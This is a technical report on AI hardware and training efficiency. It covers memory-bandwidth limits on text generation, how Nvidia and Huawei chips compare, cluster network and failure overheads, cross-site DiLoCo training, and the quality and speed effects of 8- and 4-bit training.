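A language model generates text one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chip reads all the parameters the model uses and does one multiplication and one addition with each. A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes, so the chip does one operation per byte it reads. An H100 needs to do 295 operations per byte to run at full speed.

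A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes. For each token it generates for one user, an H100 needs 4.8 milliseconds to read the parameters from memory and only 0.016 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. It can therefore generate at most 209 tokens a second for that user, and its arithmetic units are busy about 0.3 percent of the time.

Operators improve on this by handling many conversations at once, so that all of them share one reading of the parameters. But each conversation also needs its own KV cache, a stored record of the text so far, which the chip rereads for every token. If each cache takes half a gigabyte, an H100 holding the 8-billion-parameter model has room for 128 conversations. To add one token to each, it reads all 80 gigabytes of its memory and does about 2 trillion operations, not counting the smaller amount of arithmetic on the caches. This is 26 operations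 per byte, which limits the chip to 9 percent of its peak speed, or about 5,400 tokens a second.

More memory would not help much, because each extra conversation adds half a gigabyte to read. This job therefore cannot exceed 32 operations per byte on any chip.

Processing a user's prompt is different because the chip already has the whole prompt, so it can process many tokens together as large matrices. Epoch AI explains that this is why the 950PR's slower memory limits it less in prompt processing, the job Huawei designed it for. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a keynote speech for Huawei, Xu (2025) recommends the 950DT for generating text and for training, because both need high bandwidth.

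The roofline calculation supports only part of that advice. The 950PR has nearly the same balance point as the H100, which developers have used widely for training, so its slow memory should not stop it from multiplying large matrices at a similar share of its peak. The 950DT's extra bandwidth is much more useful for training that includes a lot of text generation.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers to a set of problems, a program or another model scores them, and the developer updates the parameters to make good answers more likely. Each step therefore combines memory-bound text generation with compute-bound updates. As developers move more of their training to reinforcement learning, peak FLOP/s becomes a worse guide to how much training a stock of chips can do.

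Generating a token with the 8-billion-parameter model takes 187 microseconds of chip time on an H100. Training on that token requires about six operations per parameter, or 48 billion in total, which take 69 microseconds if the chip runs at 70 percent of peak. Generation therefore takes 73 percent of the total chip time.

That share is a calculated example and would change with the job. It rises with longer answers, which need larger records, and falls when the job trains several times on the same answers. The calculation leaves out the time it takes to score answers and to copy the updated parameters to the chips that generate text. Anthony (2026) reports in *GPU utilization in post-training shapes better AI agents* that CoreWeave now fetches the new parameters from nearby machines rather than storage to shorten the delay between rounds.

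### Weighting chips by bandwidth

An analyst can define an H100-equivalent by memory bandwidth as well as by arithmetic speed. The table compares these two definitions with TPP, which weights speed by number format, and with the reinforcement learning example. The last column assumes that every chip handles 128 conversations at once and runs its updates at 70 percent of peak.

| Chip | By TPP | By 16-bit speed | By bandwidth | Reinforcement learning example |
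|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia B300 | 3.41 | 2.28 | 2.39 | 2.36 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.19 | 0.91 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The 950DT has a little over half the TPP of an H100 and about 1.2 times its bandwidth. The B300 has 6.2 times the TPP of the 950DT but only twice its bandwidth. Huawei's rounded speeds, which put the 950DT's TPP at 8,000, would raise the TPP ratio to 6.75. Epoch AI expects the 950DT to cost about $20,000, half as much as a B300. If so, the two would offer the same bandwidth per dollar, but Huawei has not published a price.

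Bandwidth is the wrong weight for pre-training, where the 950DT can do at most 55 percent of an H100's work. For a mixture of jobs, the right weight lies between the bandwidth weight and that 55 percent. On these specifications, the 950DT would match an H100 on a mixture in which the H100 spends about 83 percent of its time generating text. Weighting by bandwidth also narrows the gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's total output, though Nvidia stays far ahead.

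### Memory capacity

A chip's memory capacity limits how much of a model it can hold. The H100 has 80 gigabytes and the B300 has 288, of which SemiAnalysis counts 268 as usable. Huawei makes the 950DT with 144 or 96 gigabytes and the 950PR with 128 or 112.

When training with Adam and 32-bit numbers, the chips store each parameter, its gradient and two running averages, a total of 16 bytes per parameter. A model with 405 billion parameters needs about 6.5 terabytes, not counting each step's intermediate results. Storing that takes at least 81 H100s, 25 B300s or 45 of the larger 950DTs.

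A frontier training run uses thousands of chips, so memory per chip seldom prevents a developer from training a model. With less memory per chip, though, the developer must split the model into more pieces. Chips that hold different pieces have to exchange results during every training step, which adds network traffic that chips with more memory would avoid.

Spreading a model across more chips can also ease the memory limit. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. If one chip holds every expert and each token uses one in sixteen, a batch of 128 tokens gives each expert only about eight. The chip then reads a whole expert from memory to do very little arithmetic. Spreading the experts over 16 chips and pooling the chips' batches gives each expert about 128 tokens. Epoch AI expects Huawei's large scale-up domains to suit this arrangement,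 provided the software keeps the extra communication under control.

An H100 can read its entire memory 42 times a second, compared with 28 times for a B300 and 12.5 times for a 950PR with 128 gigabytes. When a chip fills its memory with parameters and conversation records and reads all of it for every token, this rate is also the most tokens per second each user can receive. A full B300 can serve more users at once than a full H100 because its memory is larger, but each user gets text more slowly.

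### What the formula leaves out

The formula includes caches only indirectly. Williams and colleagues count the bytes moved between the caches and main memory, so a job that reuses cached data has more operations per byte. An analyst who calculates this ratio from the mathematics alone assumes that the software uses the cache well. The formula also leaves out delays between the cache and the arithmetic units, unless the analyst repeats the calculation with the cache's own bandwidth.

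Taking the smaller of the two limits assumes that the chip loads data and calculates at the same time. If it had to alternate, the two times would add up, and a job at the balance point would run at half of peak speed. The text generation example would slow down by only about 8 percent, because it spends little time on arithmetic.

The balance points for AI chips in the first table use the manufacturers' bandwidth figures, while Williams and colleagues measured what each memory system could sustain. Their Xeon server was rated to read 21.3 gigabytes a second but sustained at most 11.2. If AI chips also fall short of their rated bandwidth, their balance points are higher than the table shows, and they generate text more slowly than calculated.

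Poor software lowers both limits. Williams and colleagues draw these losses as ceilings below the roof. On the Opteron X2, code that did not use the processor's parallel arithmetic units could reach only 2.2 billion operations a second, an eighth of the peak. Software causes similar gaps on AI chips. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis tests on a GB300 rack in which two programs for running models produced 1,920 and 9,228 tokens a second per GPU, at about the same speed for each user.

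Software differences make it hard to compare chips from different makers. Blablová and Rahman report that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, found that the Ascend 910C has about 60 percent of an H100's performance. They apply this figure to the H100's theoretical peak and conclude that the 910C reaches about 80 percent of its own peak. But if an H100 reaches 700 to 750 trillion operations a second in practice, 60 percent of that is 420 to 450 trillion, or 56 to 60 percent of the 910C's peak. DeepSeek's test also measured performance in running models, which depends heavily on memory bandwidth, so it is weak evidence about the 910C's arithmetic speed in training.

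## Calculating the limits set by networks and cluster size

The roofline formula covers only a single chip. In a cluster, a slow network can leave chips idle even when their memory is fast enough. Larger clusters also break down more often and spend more time waiting for their slowest chip.

### The time one training step takes

A simple estimate adds two terms:

Step time = time computing + time exchanging data.

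Suppose a developer trains a model the size of Meta's largest Llama 3, which has 405 billion parameters in 126 layers and passes 16,384 numbers per token from each layer to the next. The cluster has 200 of Nvidia's Blackwell NVL72 racks, or 14,400 GPUs, and processes 16 million tokens in each training step. Each rack holds a full copy of the model and processes 80,000 of those tokens. Inside the rack, nine groups of eight GPUs each handle 14 layers.

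Each GPU must do 2.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per step (80,000 tokens × 6 × 405 billion parameters, divided by 72). This takes 1.54 seconds at 70 percent of the GPU's 16-bit peak of 2,500 trillion operations a second. An H100 reaches roughly the same percentage of its own peak on large matrices.

The eight GPUs in a group each calculate part of a layer's output and must add the parts together before continuing. They do this four times per layer, twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. Each sum covers 2.6 gigabytes, and with the usual method each GPU sends 1.75 times that. Over 14 layers, each GPU sends 257 gigabytes per step.

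According to Epoch AI, a GPU in a Blackwell NVL72 rack can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others in the rack but only 100 gigabytes a second to the rest of the cluster. At the end of the step, each GPU also combines its share of the gradient, the record of how each parameter should change, with the shares of its counterparts in the other racks. This transfers another 22 gigabytes, always over the slower network.

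| Seconds per step | Each group inside one rack | Each group spread over eight racks |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| Exchanges within groups | 0.29 | 2.57 |
| Gradient exchange between racks | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Total | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| MFU | 53% | 25% |

The chips are the same in both columns, yet the cluster trains half as fast if the heavy traffic has to leave the rack.

Adding the terms slightly overstates the time, because software can run some transfers while the chips compute. This overlap works well for the gradient exchange but poorly for the sums within a layer, since the next calculation needs their result. However, the example understates the time by leaving out how long groups wait for output from each other's layers.

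### Chips in two places

Suppose the developer splits the same 200 racks evenly between two sites, with a link of one terabit (125 gigabytes) a second between them. The sites have to combine their gradients in every step, so each sends 810 gigabytes to the other. This takes 6.5 seconds and lengthens the step to about 8.5 seconds.

One site alone, working on half as many tokens per step, would finish each step in 2.05 seconds and train on 3.9 million tokens a second, compared with 1.9 million for the two sites together. Adding the second site increases throughput only if the link between them carries more than about 3 terabits a second. The link would have to carry 29 terabits a second for the transfer between sites to take no longer than the one between racks.

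A compute total includes every chip at both sites. But with standard training methods, the developer would do better to run a separate job at each site than one job across both.

### Nvidia's and Huawei's scale-up domains

The example depends on having enough chips connected by the fast links. Epoch AI compares how Nvidia and Huawei connect them. The link speeds in this table are for one direction.

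| Scale-up domain | Chips | Link per chip (TB/s) | Full speed between all chips | Available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 | yes | now |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Rubin) | 72 | 1.8 | yes | second half of 2026 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 | yes | now |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 1.0 | no | end of 2026 |

A network is non-blocking if every chip can send data at full speed at the same time, whichever chips it sends to. Engineers usually check this using bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half of the system can send data to the other half. Blackwell's NVL72 passes this test, so a developer can place work anywhere in the rack without slowing it down.

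Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 is also non-blocking, and it has more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's Blackwell rack. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) report in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that the system can perform 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, almost double the Nvidia rack's rate. It spans 16 racks, too far apart for copper cables, so Huawei joined them with optical links that need 6,912 transceivers. The system draws 4.1 times as much power as Nvidia's rack. Nvidia announced a 256-GPU system with optical links in 2022 but dropped it because it was expensive and unreliable and used a lot of power.

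The CloudMatrix's links are slower than Nvidia's, but so are its chips. Each Ascend 910C does about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If one did the same work per step as a GPU in the example, again at 70 percent of its peak, the exchanges within groups would add 13 percent to its computing time, compared with 19 percent on Blackwell. The network therefore doesn't justify discounting the 910C's rated speed more heavily than Blackwell's, although Huawei's less mature software may.

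The SuperPoD is harder to judge because Huawei has not published its bisection bandwidth or the speed between any given pair of chips. Huawei joins 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod of 1,024 chips, and eight pods through a further layer of switches. Each chip can send 1 terabyte a second into this shared network, but congestion may slow traffic to distant chips. Huawei advertises 2 terabytes a second, which Epoch AI takes to count both directions.

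The missing numbers could change this assessment a lot. If, for illustration, the top layer of switches carried only a quarter of what the chips can send, a chip would get 250 gigabytes a second to another pod, which is less than the CloudMatrix provides between any two chips but 2.5 times what a Blackwell GPU gets outside its rack. The SuperPoD could therefore suit training well if software keeps the heaviest exchanges within a rack. For mixture-of-experts models spread over many chips, bandwidth matters less than how many messages a chip can handle, because, according to Huawei, 96 percent of the messages are only two bytes long.

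Google made a similar trade-off before Huawei did. Its TPUv7 pods hold 9,216 chips in cubes of 64, and optical switches connect the cubes. Performance depends on where in the pod the software places each part of the job.

### Waiting for the slowest chip

The step-time formula assumes that all chips finish computing together, but one slow chip, which engineers call a straggler, makes the rest wait.

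Stragglers, chips that finish a step late, waste a larger share of training time as clusters grow. Suppose each chip has a one in 100,000 chance of running a second late in any given step, perhaps because it overheats. A late chip would hold up about 1 percent of steps in a cluster of 1,000 chips, about 10 percent with 10,000 chips, and 63 percent with 100,000. If a step normally takes two seconds, the largest cluster would lose almost a quarter of its time to these delays.

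In a cluster that mixes chip generations, the slower chips are permanent stragglers. For example, 10,000 B300s and 10,000 H100s have a combined 16-bit peak of 32.4 quintillion operations a second. If the software gives every chip the same amount of work, the B300s have to wait for the H100s, and the cluster can reach at most 19.8 quintillion, or 61 percent of that peak. The B300s alone could reach 22.5 quintillion, so adding the H100s slows the run down.

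Developers can avoid this by giving the slower chips less work, but that takes effort because a share of the model sized for a B300's 288 gigabytes of memory won't fit in an H100's 80. They can also run a separate job on each generation. Some mixtures do little harm. The 200,000 chips that Pilz and colleagues counted in Colossus 1 were H100s and H200s, which have the same arithmetic speed.

### Failures and checkpoints

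If failures are independent, a cluster's mean time between failures is that of one chip divided by the number of chips, the same calculation Reddi uses for servers.

*Checkmate* (2025), a paper on saving a model's state during training, uses the failure rate Meta reported for Llama 3, 2 per 100,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have a failure every five hours on average, and one of 100,000 GPUs every 30 minutes. In *SPARe* (2026), Lee, Chen and colleagues extrapolate from the same run to a failure every five minutes at 600,000 GPUs.

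Other estimates of the failure rate differ by about a factor of three. *FFTrainer* (2025) puts the average time between faults at 80,000 to 100,000 hours per GPU, counting only faults in the GPU itself and not those in networks, disks or servers. *From Detection to Recovery*, a 2026 study of a 504-GPU cluster, found one failure every 56 hours, or one per 28,000 GPU-hours.

Frequent checkpoints take time away from training, while rare ones mean repeating more work after each crash. Young published the standard formula for the best interval in 1974, and Daly later refined it:

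Best interval = √(2 × time to save a checkpoint × mean time between failures).

The formula assumes that a crash loses, on average, half the work done between saves. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) supports this as a rough estimate. Its 23 crashed runs lost an average of 0.98 hours on a cluster that saved about every 2.2 hours. Individual losses ranged from a few minutes to about three hours.

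If saving a checkpoint takes one minute, the best interval between saves is 24 minutes for 10,000 chips and just under 8 minutes for 100,000. Saving checkpoints and repeating work lost after failures together take up about 8 percent of the time on the smaller cluster and 26 percent on the larger one.

The formula leaves out the time it takes to restart. Lee and colleagues give a version that includes it. In their version, with *s* for the save time, *R* for the restart time, *M* for the mean time between failures and *T* for the interval:

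T = s + √(s² + 2s(M + R))

Share of time spent on useful work = M(1 − s/T) ÷ (M + T/2 + R)

The table uses a one-minute save and a ten-minute restart, both invented.

| | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time between failures | 5 hours | 30 minutes |
| Best interval | 26 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Share of time spent on useful work | 89% | 60% |

Ten times as many chips do only 6.7 times as much useful work. Better engineering can recover most of the loss. If saving took ten seconds and restarting took one minute, the large cluster's useful share would rise to 87 percent.

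But fast restarts are hard at this scale. Before training can resume, the chips have to set up their communication groups again, which FFTrainer reports can take 1,000 seconds with 2,048 GPUs. Lee and colleagues estimate that a cluster of more than 600,000 GPUs may need over an hour per restart. Such a cluster would hardly train at all if it failed every five minutes.

Their proposed remedy has several groups of chips hold the same pieces of data, so that the run can continue when a group drops out. Each step then takes two to three times as much arithmetic. In their simulations of up to 600,000 GPUs, training took 40 to 50 percent less time than with full duplication of the work, but more than half of the chips' arithmetic would still be redundant work done to protect against failures. There is little evidence on which method of handling failures works best in practice. *FailBench* (2026),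 which set out to test eight methods on the same hardware, found no earlier study that had compared them on one cluster.

### The largest clusters and the total stock

Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest single AI site has doubled every seven months since xAI launched Colossus 1 in 2024, from about 100,000 H100e that September to 1.1 million in the summer of 2026. Colossus 2 in Memphis now has the most computing power. Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site has more electrical power, at 1,037 megawatts compared with 946 for Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

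Each of these sites holds only a small share of the world's AI chips. The largest at the end of 2025 had about 470,000 H100e, or 2.4 percent of the roughly 20 million that Epoch AI estimates companies had sold by then. Colossus 2 is more than twice as big, but Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make chips equal to another 23 million H100e in 2026, so Colossus 2 will probably have under 3 percent of the world's total at the end of that year.

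AI developers vary widely in the share of their compute that is in one place. The table compares Epoch AI's estimate of the compute each developer used at the end of 2025 with the largest site in Epoch AI's data that it was using then.

| Developer | Compute used (H100e) | Largest site (H100e) | Largest site as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 370,000 (Fairwater Atlanta) | 21% |
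| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 210,000 (New Albany) | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 470,000 (New Carlisle) | 39% |
| Meta | 996,000 | 170,000 (Temple) | 17% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 278,000 (Colossus 2) | 45% |

SpaceXAI, which now owns xAI's Colossus sites, had the least compute of the five but a larger single site than Google DeepMind or Meta. The ranking can change within weeks. Meta's Prometheus site reached about 410,000 H100e by mid-January 2026, which would have raised Meta's share to 41 percent.

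The shares are also upper limits on what one run could use, because companies may share a site and its chips may not all be on one network. Microsoft uses part of Fairwater Atlanta. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists Anthropic, the coding-tool company Cursor and SpaceXAI as users of the Colossus 2 site, which SpaceXAI built in phases of 110,000 to 220,000 GPUs.

The Chinese sites in Epoch AI's data are much smaller. Alibaba's Zhangbei site had about 130,000 H100e in January 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100e, about a fourteenth of Colossus 2's capacity.

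### Training across sites

These limits matter less if a developer can train one model at several sites without exchanging data in every step. Pilz and colleagues project that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, more than any existing industrial site, and expect power shortages to push developers towards spreading their training runs over several locations.

The best-known method is DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each site, or "learner", has its own copy of the model and trains it on different text for a set number of steps. The learners then average how much their copies have changed since their common starting point and use that average to make one larger update. If they do this every 100 steps, they exchange a hundredth as much data. In the two-site example above, the 6.5-second exchange would happen once every 205 seconds and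 add about 3 percent to the training time.

A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, splits the parameters into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues, so the link between sites never carries the whole model at once. But the learners still have to synchronize, so one that fails or falls behind delays the rest.

Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) removes that wait. A central program merges each fragment as soon as a minimum number of learners have reported, and a learner that missed the update picks it up later. The team simulated how much useful work large clusters would do if each chip failed once a year on average:

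| Share of chip time doing useful work | 150,000 chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72% | 18% |
| Standard training that can continue without failed chips | 88% | 40% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 learners | 98% | 80% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 learners | 99% | 86% |

A run with 16 learners loses about the same share of its chip time to failures as a standard run with a sixteenth of the chips, because a failure stops only the learner it happens in.

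These percentages depend heavily on the assumptions. The simulation assumes one failure per chip per year, which is nearly six times Meta's rate and means a failure every three and a half minutes at 150,000 chips. Standard training still does useful work 72 percent of the time in the simulation, compared with 60 percent in the calculation above, where failures came only every half hour. The difference comes mostly from restarts, which take tens of seconds in the simulation and ten minutes in the calculation. If developers can restart runs in tens of seconds, they have less to gain from splitting a run into learners.

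The evidence on model quality comes from much smaller systems. The DeepMind team trained on thousands of real chips and simulated a larger cluster with failures by using less data in each step. The team reports that the resulting models performed about as well on text and images as models from standard training, and that later fine-tuning worked normally.

Earlier experiments used fewer chips and mostly smaller models. The first DiLoCo experiments used eight learners and models of up to 400 million parameters. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, on up to 112 GPUs across three continents. A 2025 variant, DiLoCoX, trained a model of 107 billion parameters over links of one gigabit a second, heavily compressing the data it sent.

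Newer work mostly tries to reduce the overhead of the exchanges or make them more tolerant of faults. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) drops the requirement that all learners synchronize together, and *HeLoCo* (2026) adapts the approach to devices of unequal speed. The gossip version learns about as well as ordinary DiLoCo, sometimes slightly worse. Any quality DiLoCo loses relative to standard training would be an additional loss.

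If these results hold for frontier models, the links between sites would no longer be the main obstacle, but each learner would still have to hold a full copy of the model and finish its steps at a reasonable speed, with the same fast links inside racks as any other run. A company with a dozen such sites could combine them for one run. Google, whose largest site held 13 percent of DeepMind's compute, would gain more from this than SpaceXAI. A company with the same amount of compute in small server rooms with slow networks would gain little.

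## Experiments with low-precision training

A compute total based on 8-bit or 4-bit speeds assumes that developers can train equally good models at those precisions, and that training speeds up as much as the chip's listed speeds would imply. Experiments support the first assumption fairly well and the second much less.

### How mixed-precision training works

Developers who train in 8 or 4 bits use these formats only for the most compute-intensive arithmetic, so engineers call the method mixed-precision training. They do the rest in 32 bits or in BF16, the 16-bit format that *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes as standard practice.

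Most of a language model's arithmetic takes place in linear layers, which multiply their input by a matrix of parameters. Training one takes three matrix multiplications. The first computes the layer's output, and the other two compute how the error depends on the layer's input and on its parameters. In the 4-bit recipe of Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), the software rounds the inputs of all three multiplications to 4 bits, and the chip adds up the products in higher precision. Attention, which relates tokens to one another, stays in 16 or 32 bits, as do the normalization steps and the embeddings, which turn tokens into numbers.

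The software also keeps a master copy of every parameter in 32 bits. *SNIP* (2026), a method for mixing 8-bit and 4-bit layers, does the same. The 4-bit format on Nvidia's chips can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. A parameter of 1 stored that way could move only to 0.5 or 1.5, so an update of 0.001 would be lost to rounding. These updates add up in the master copy. After about 250 of them, the parameter passes 1.25 and its 4-bit copy changes to 1.5.

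Real parameters are often much smaller than 0.5, so the software divides each block of neighbouring numbers by a shared scaling factor that turns the largest into 6. If the largest number in a block is 0.03, the factor is 0.005. A neighbour of 0.012 becomes 2.4, rounds to 2, and counts as 0.010 in the calculation. But if the block also contained 0.3, the factor would be 0.05, and the 0.012 would become 0.24 and round to zero. One unusually large number can therefore make others in its block round to zero, and using small blocks limits how many are affected.

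Nvidia's Blackwell chips support two 4-bit formats that differ in their scaling. In MXFP4, an open standard, each block of 32 numbers shares a scaling factor that must be a power of two. In Nvidia's own NVFP4, each block has only 16 numbers, the factor can take finer values, and a second factor covers the whole matrix. Including the block factors, NVFP4 uses 4.5 bits per number.

FP8 usually uses one bit for the sign, four for the exponent, which sets the number's rough size, and three for its significant digits. It can represent up to 256 values, compared with NVFP4's 16, so it tolerates coarser scaling. In the FP8 run that Nvidia used as a baseline, each block of 128 × 128 parameters shared one scaling factor.

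The NVFP4 recipe adds two more protections. Stochastic rounding turns 2.4 into 2 in 60 percent of cases and into 3 in 40 percent, so rounding errors in the gradients average out. Random Hadamard transforms mix neighbouring numbers before rounding, which spreads an outlier over many values. Both add work that 16-bit training does not need.

### Model quality at 8 and 4 bits

Researchers first tried to predict how low precision affects a model's error with scaling laws, formulas that relate the error to the model's size and training data. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, proposed that training with fewer bits acts like removing some of the model's parameters. By their formula, training a larger model in lower precision may be the best use of a given amount of compute. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reports that this formula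 predicted the results of low-precision experiments very poorly. Its revised law also accounts for the block size and how the format divides its bits. It implies that past a certain amount of data, further low-precision training makes a model worse, though larger models and smaller blocks raise that amount.

The best-known evidence for 8-bit training is DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. According to *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026), it was the first successful use of FP8 training with block scaling at that size. This shows that a developer can train a very large model in FP8, but measuring how much quality was lost would require a second run in 16 bits for comparison.

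Nvidia, which sells the chips, has run most of the large controlled tests of 4-bit training. After Nvidia's 2025 study, *What Matters for NVFP4 Training* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) combined the best parts of several recipes, and Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports a test on a model with 550 billion parameters. The table gives the loss gap, the percentage by which the 4-bit run's loss exceeded that of a higher-precision run. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token.

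| Study | Model size (parameters) | Tokens trained in NVFP4 | Compared with | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | FP8 | under 1% for most of the run, just over 1.5% at the end |
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | about 1.5% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 1.2% |
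| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 0.81% |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion | 20 trillion | short continuations in BF16 | under 0.4% on average |

The gaps barely appear in test scores. The 12-billion-parameter 4-bit model scored 62.58 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and the FP8 version scored 62.62. The 4-bit model did slightly better in mathematics but worse in coding, where it averaged 56.7 against 59.5 for the FP8 model. Nvidia's researchers suspect that noise in the coding tests explains the difference. Because the baseline was itself trained in FP8, the comparison doesn't measure any quality lost by using 8 bits instead of a higher precision.

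All the runs in the table kept some layers in higher precision, typically the last 15 percent of the network. Without this, training can fail. With every linear layer in 4 bits, the 8-billion-parameter model of Agrusa and colleagues diverged after 300 billion tokens, meaning its loss stopped improving and shot up. The same study found that the ranking of recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker recipes often looked better early on.

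*Full-Stack FP4* (2026) describes a method that uses 4 bits in every block of the model and in part of attention. Its component tests trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, and short experiments with small models prove little. Even at that scale, two of the attention multiplications had to stay in BF16 because rounding them caused large errors.

The 550-billion-parameter run is the closest to frontier scale. Nvidia copied the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens of 4-bit training, switched each copy to BF16, and trained it for another 74 billion tokens. Over the first 5 billion of those tokens, the 4-bit run's loss was 0.27, 0.28 and 0.25 percent higher than the copies'. The 2025 scaling law implies that low precision does more harm as data accumulates, but the gap did not widen. However, each copy had already trained on trillions of tokens in 4 bits, and a model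 trained in BF16 from the start might have pulled further ahead. Training diverged late in the run, but the BF16 copy diverged in the same way, so the number format was probably not the cause.

Nvidia noticed one side effect in an earlier model with 120 billion parameters, trained on 25 trillion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that by the end of training, 7 percent of its parameters had a gradient of exactly zero, so the data gave no signal for changing them. In a separate test on a smaller model, NVFP4 produced about three times as many zero gradients as BF16 after a trillion tokens, and the number returned to normal when the researchers switched to BF16. Very small gradients apparently round to zero in 4 bits, but the effect on the finished model is unclear.

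### What a small loss gap costs in compute

Closing a gap of even 1 percent can take a lot of extra training. In its 2025 study, Nvidia also trained the 8-billion-parameter model in MXFP4, which left a gap of about 2.5 percent to BF16, compared with 1.5 percent for NVFP4. MXFP4 needed 36 percent more tokens to catch up with NVFP4. A Blackwell chip does the same number of operations per second in both formats, so a total in FLOP/s or TPP counts them equally. *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware* (2026) reports that replacing 8-bit arithmetic with MXFP4 can also raise the number of tokens a model needs, or destabilize training.

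That result suggests that each percentage point of loss is equivalent to roughly 36 percent more tokens. At that rate, the 0.3 percent gap in Nvidia's largest run would equal about 10 percent more tokens, and the 1.2 percent gap of the 8-billion-parameter model about 45 percent. This estimate comes from one comparison on one small model, so it only indicates the scale of the problem. A developer who cares about test scores rather than loss might see no penalty, since most of the differences in scores are within the noise.

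### Speed on paper and in practice

Only part of a training step gets faster when a developer switches to a shorter format. The formula for the whole step, known as Amdahl's law, is:

Speed-up of the whole step = 1 ÷ (1 − share + share ÷ speed-up of that share)

Suppose a training step takes 100 seconds, and 80 of those seconds go to operations that become twice as fast. Those operations now take 40 seconds and the rest still takes 20, so the step takes 60 seconds and is 1.67 times as fast. If the operations become four times as fast, the step takes 40 seconds and is 2.5 times as fast. Speeding up these operations alone can't bring the step below 20 seconds.

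The operations themselves also fall short of their rated speed-up. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, timed multiplications of large matrices on Nvidia's GB200. The table shows their results relative to BF16, with the formula applied using the same 80 percent share.

| Format | Rated speed-up over BF16 | Measured speed-up | Whole step, rated | Whole step, measured |
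|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.67 | 1.57 |
| NVFP4 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 2.50 | 2.31 |

Part of the shortfall comes from handling the scaling factors, which takes up more of the time when matrices are small.

Many runs spend less than 80 percent of their time multiplying large matrices. A 16-bit run with an MFU of 40 percent, on chips that reach about 75 percent of peak FLOP/s when multiplying large matrices, spends only about 53 percent of its time on those multiplications. At the rated speeds, FP8 would make that run 1.4 times as fast, and NVFP4 1.7 times as fast. The actual gains would be smaller because some layers stay in BF16.

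Measured gains for whole training runs are smaller still. In *Dory1.0-4B*, Fishman, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters in NVFP4 on about 4.5 trillion tokens and report that training was about 20 percent faster than in BF16. The formula gives this speedup if only 22 percent of the step became four times as fast. The rest of the step presumably includes communication, the work left in 16 bits, and the extra rounding and mixing, but the paper does not break it down.

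If the same 22 percent became six times as fast, the B300's rated speedup, the gain in training speed would rise only from 20 to 23 percent. The B300 has 50 percent more TPP than the B200, but a run like this one would train only about 2 percent faster on it.

Pedersen and colleagues also followed a run on 6,144 GB200 GPUs for 711 hours. The run normally mixed NVFP4, FP8 and BF16, but the engineers switched it to BF16 alone during several debugging periods. The useful arithmetic per GPU stayed roughly constant, so the shorter formats seem to have added little or no speed. The comparison was not controlled, and the engineers may have changed other settings while debugging. Still, this is the largest run in these studies with such a comparison, and it does not support a fourfold gain.

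Low-precision training also complicates comparisons of MFU. For a run that mixes formats, Pedersen and colleagues calculate a combined peak speed by dividing the total operations by the time the chip would need if it did each one at the peak speed of its format. If half the operations use 4 bits, at 10,000 trillion a second, and half use 16 bits, at 2,500 trillion, the combined peak is 4,000 trillion. A GPU that does 800 trillion useful operations a second then has an MFU of 20 percent. If the run switched entirely to BF16 and the model trained at the same speed, MFU would rise to 32 percent.

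Shorter formats can also help with parts of training other than multiplication, but the formula leaves out these gains unless the analyst counts those parts too. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* estimates that FP8 saves about 16 gigabytes of memory per GPU when training DeepSeek-V3 and speeds up the transfer of parameters between chips. A run that spends most of its time on communication could gain more from smaller transfers than from faster arithmetic.

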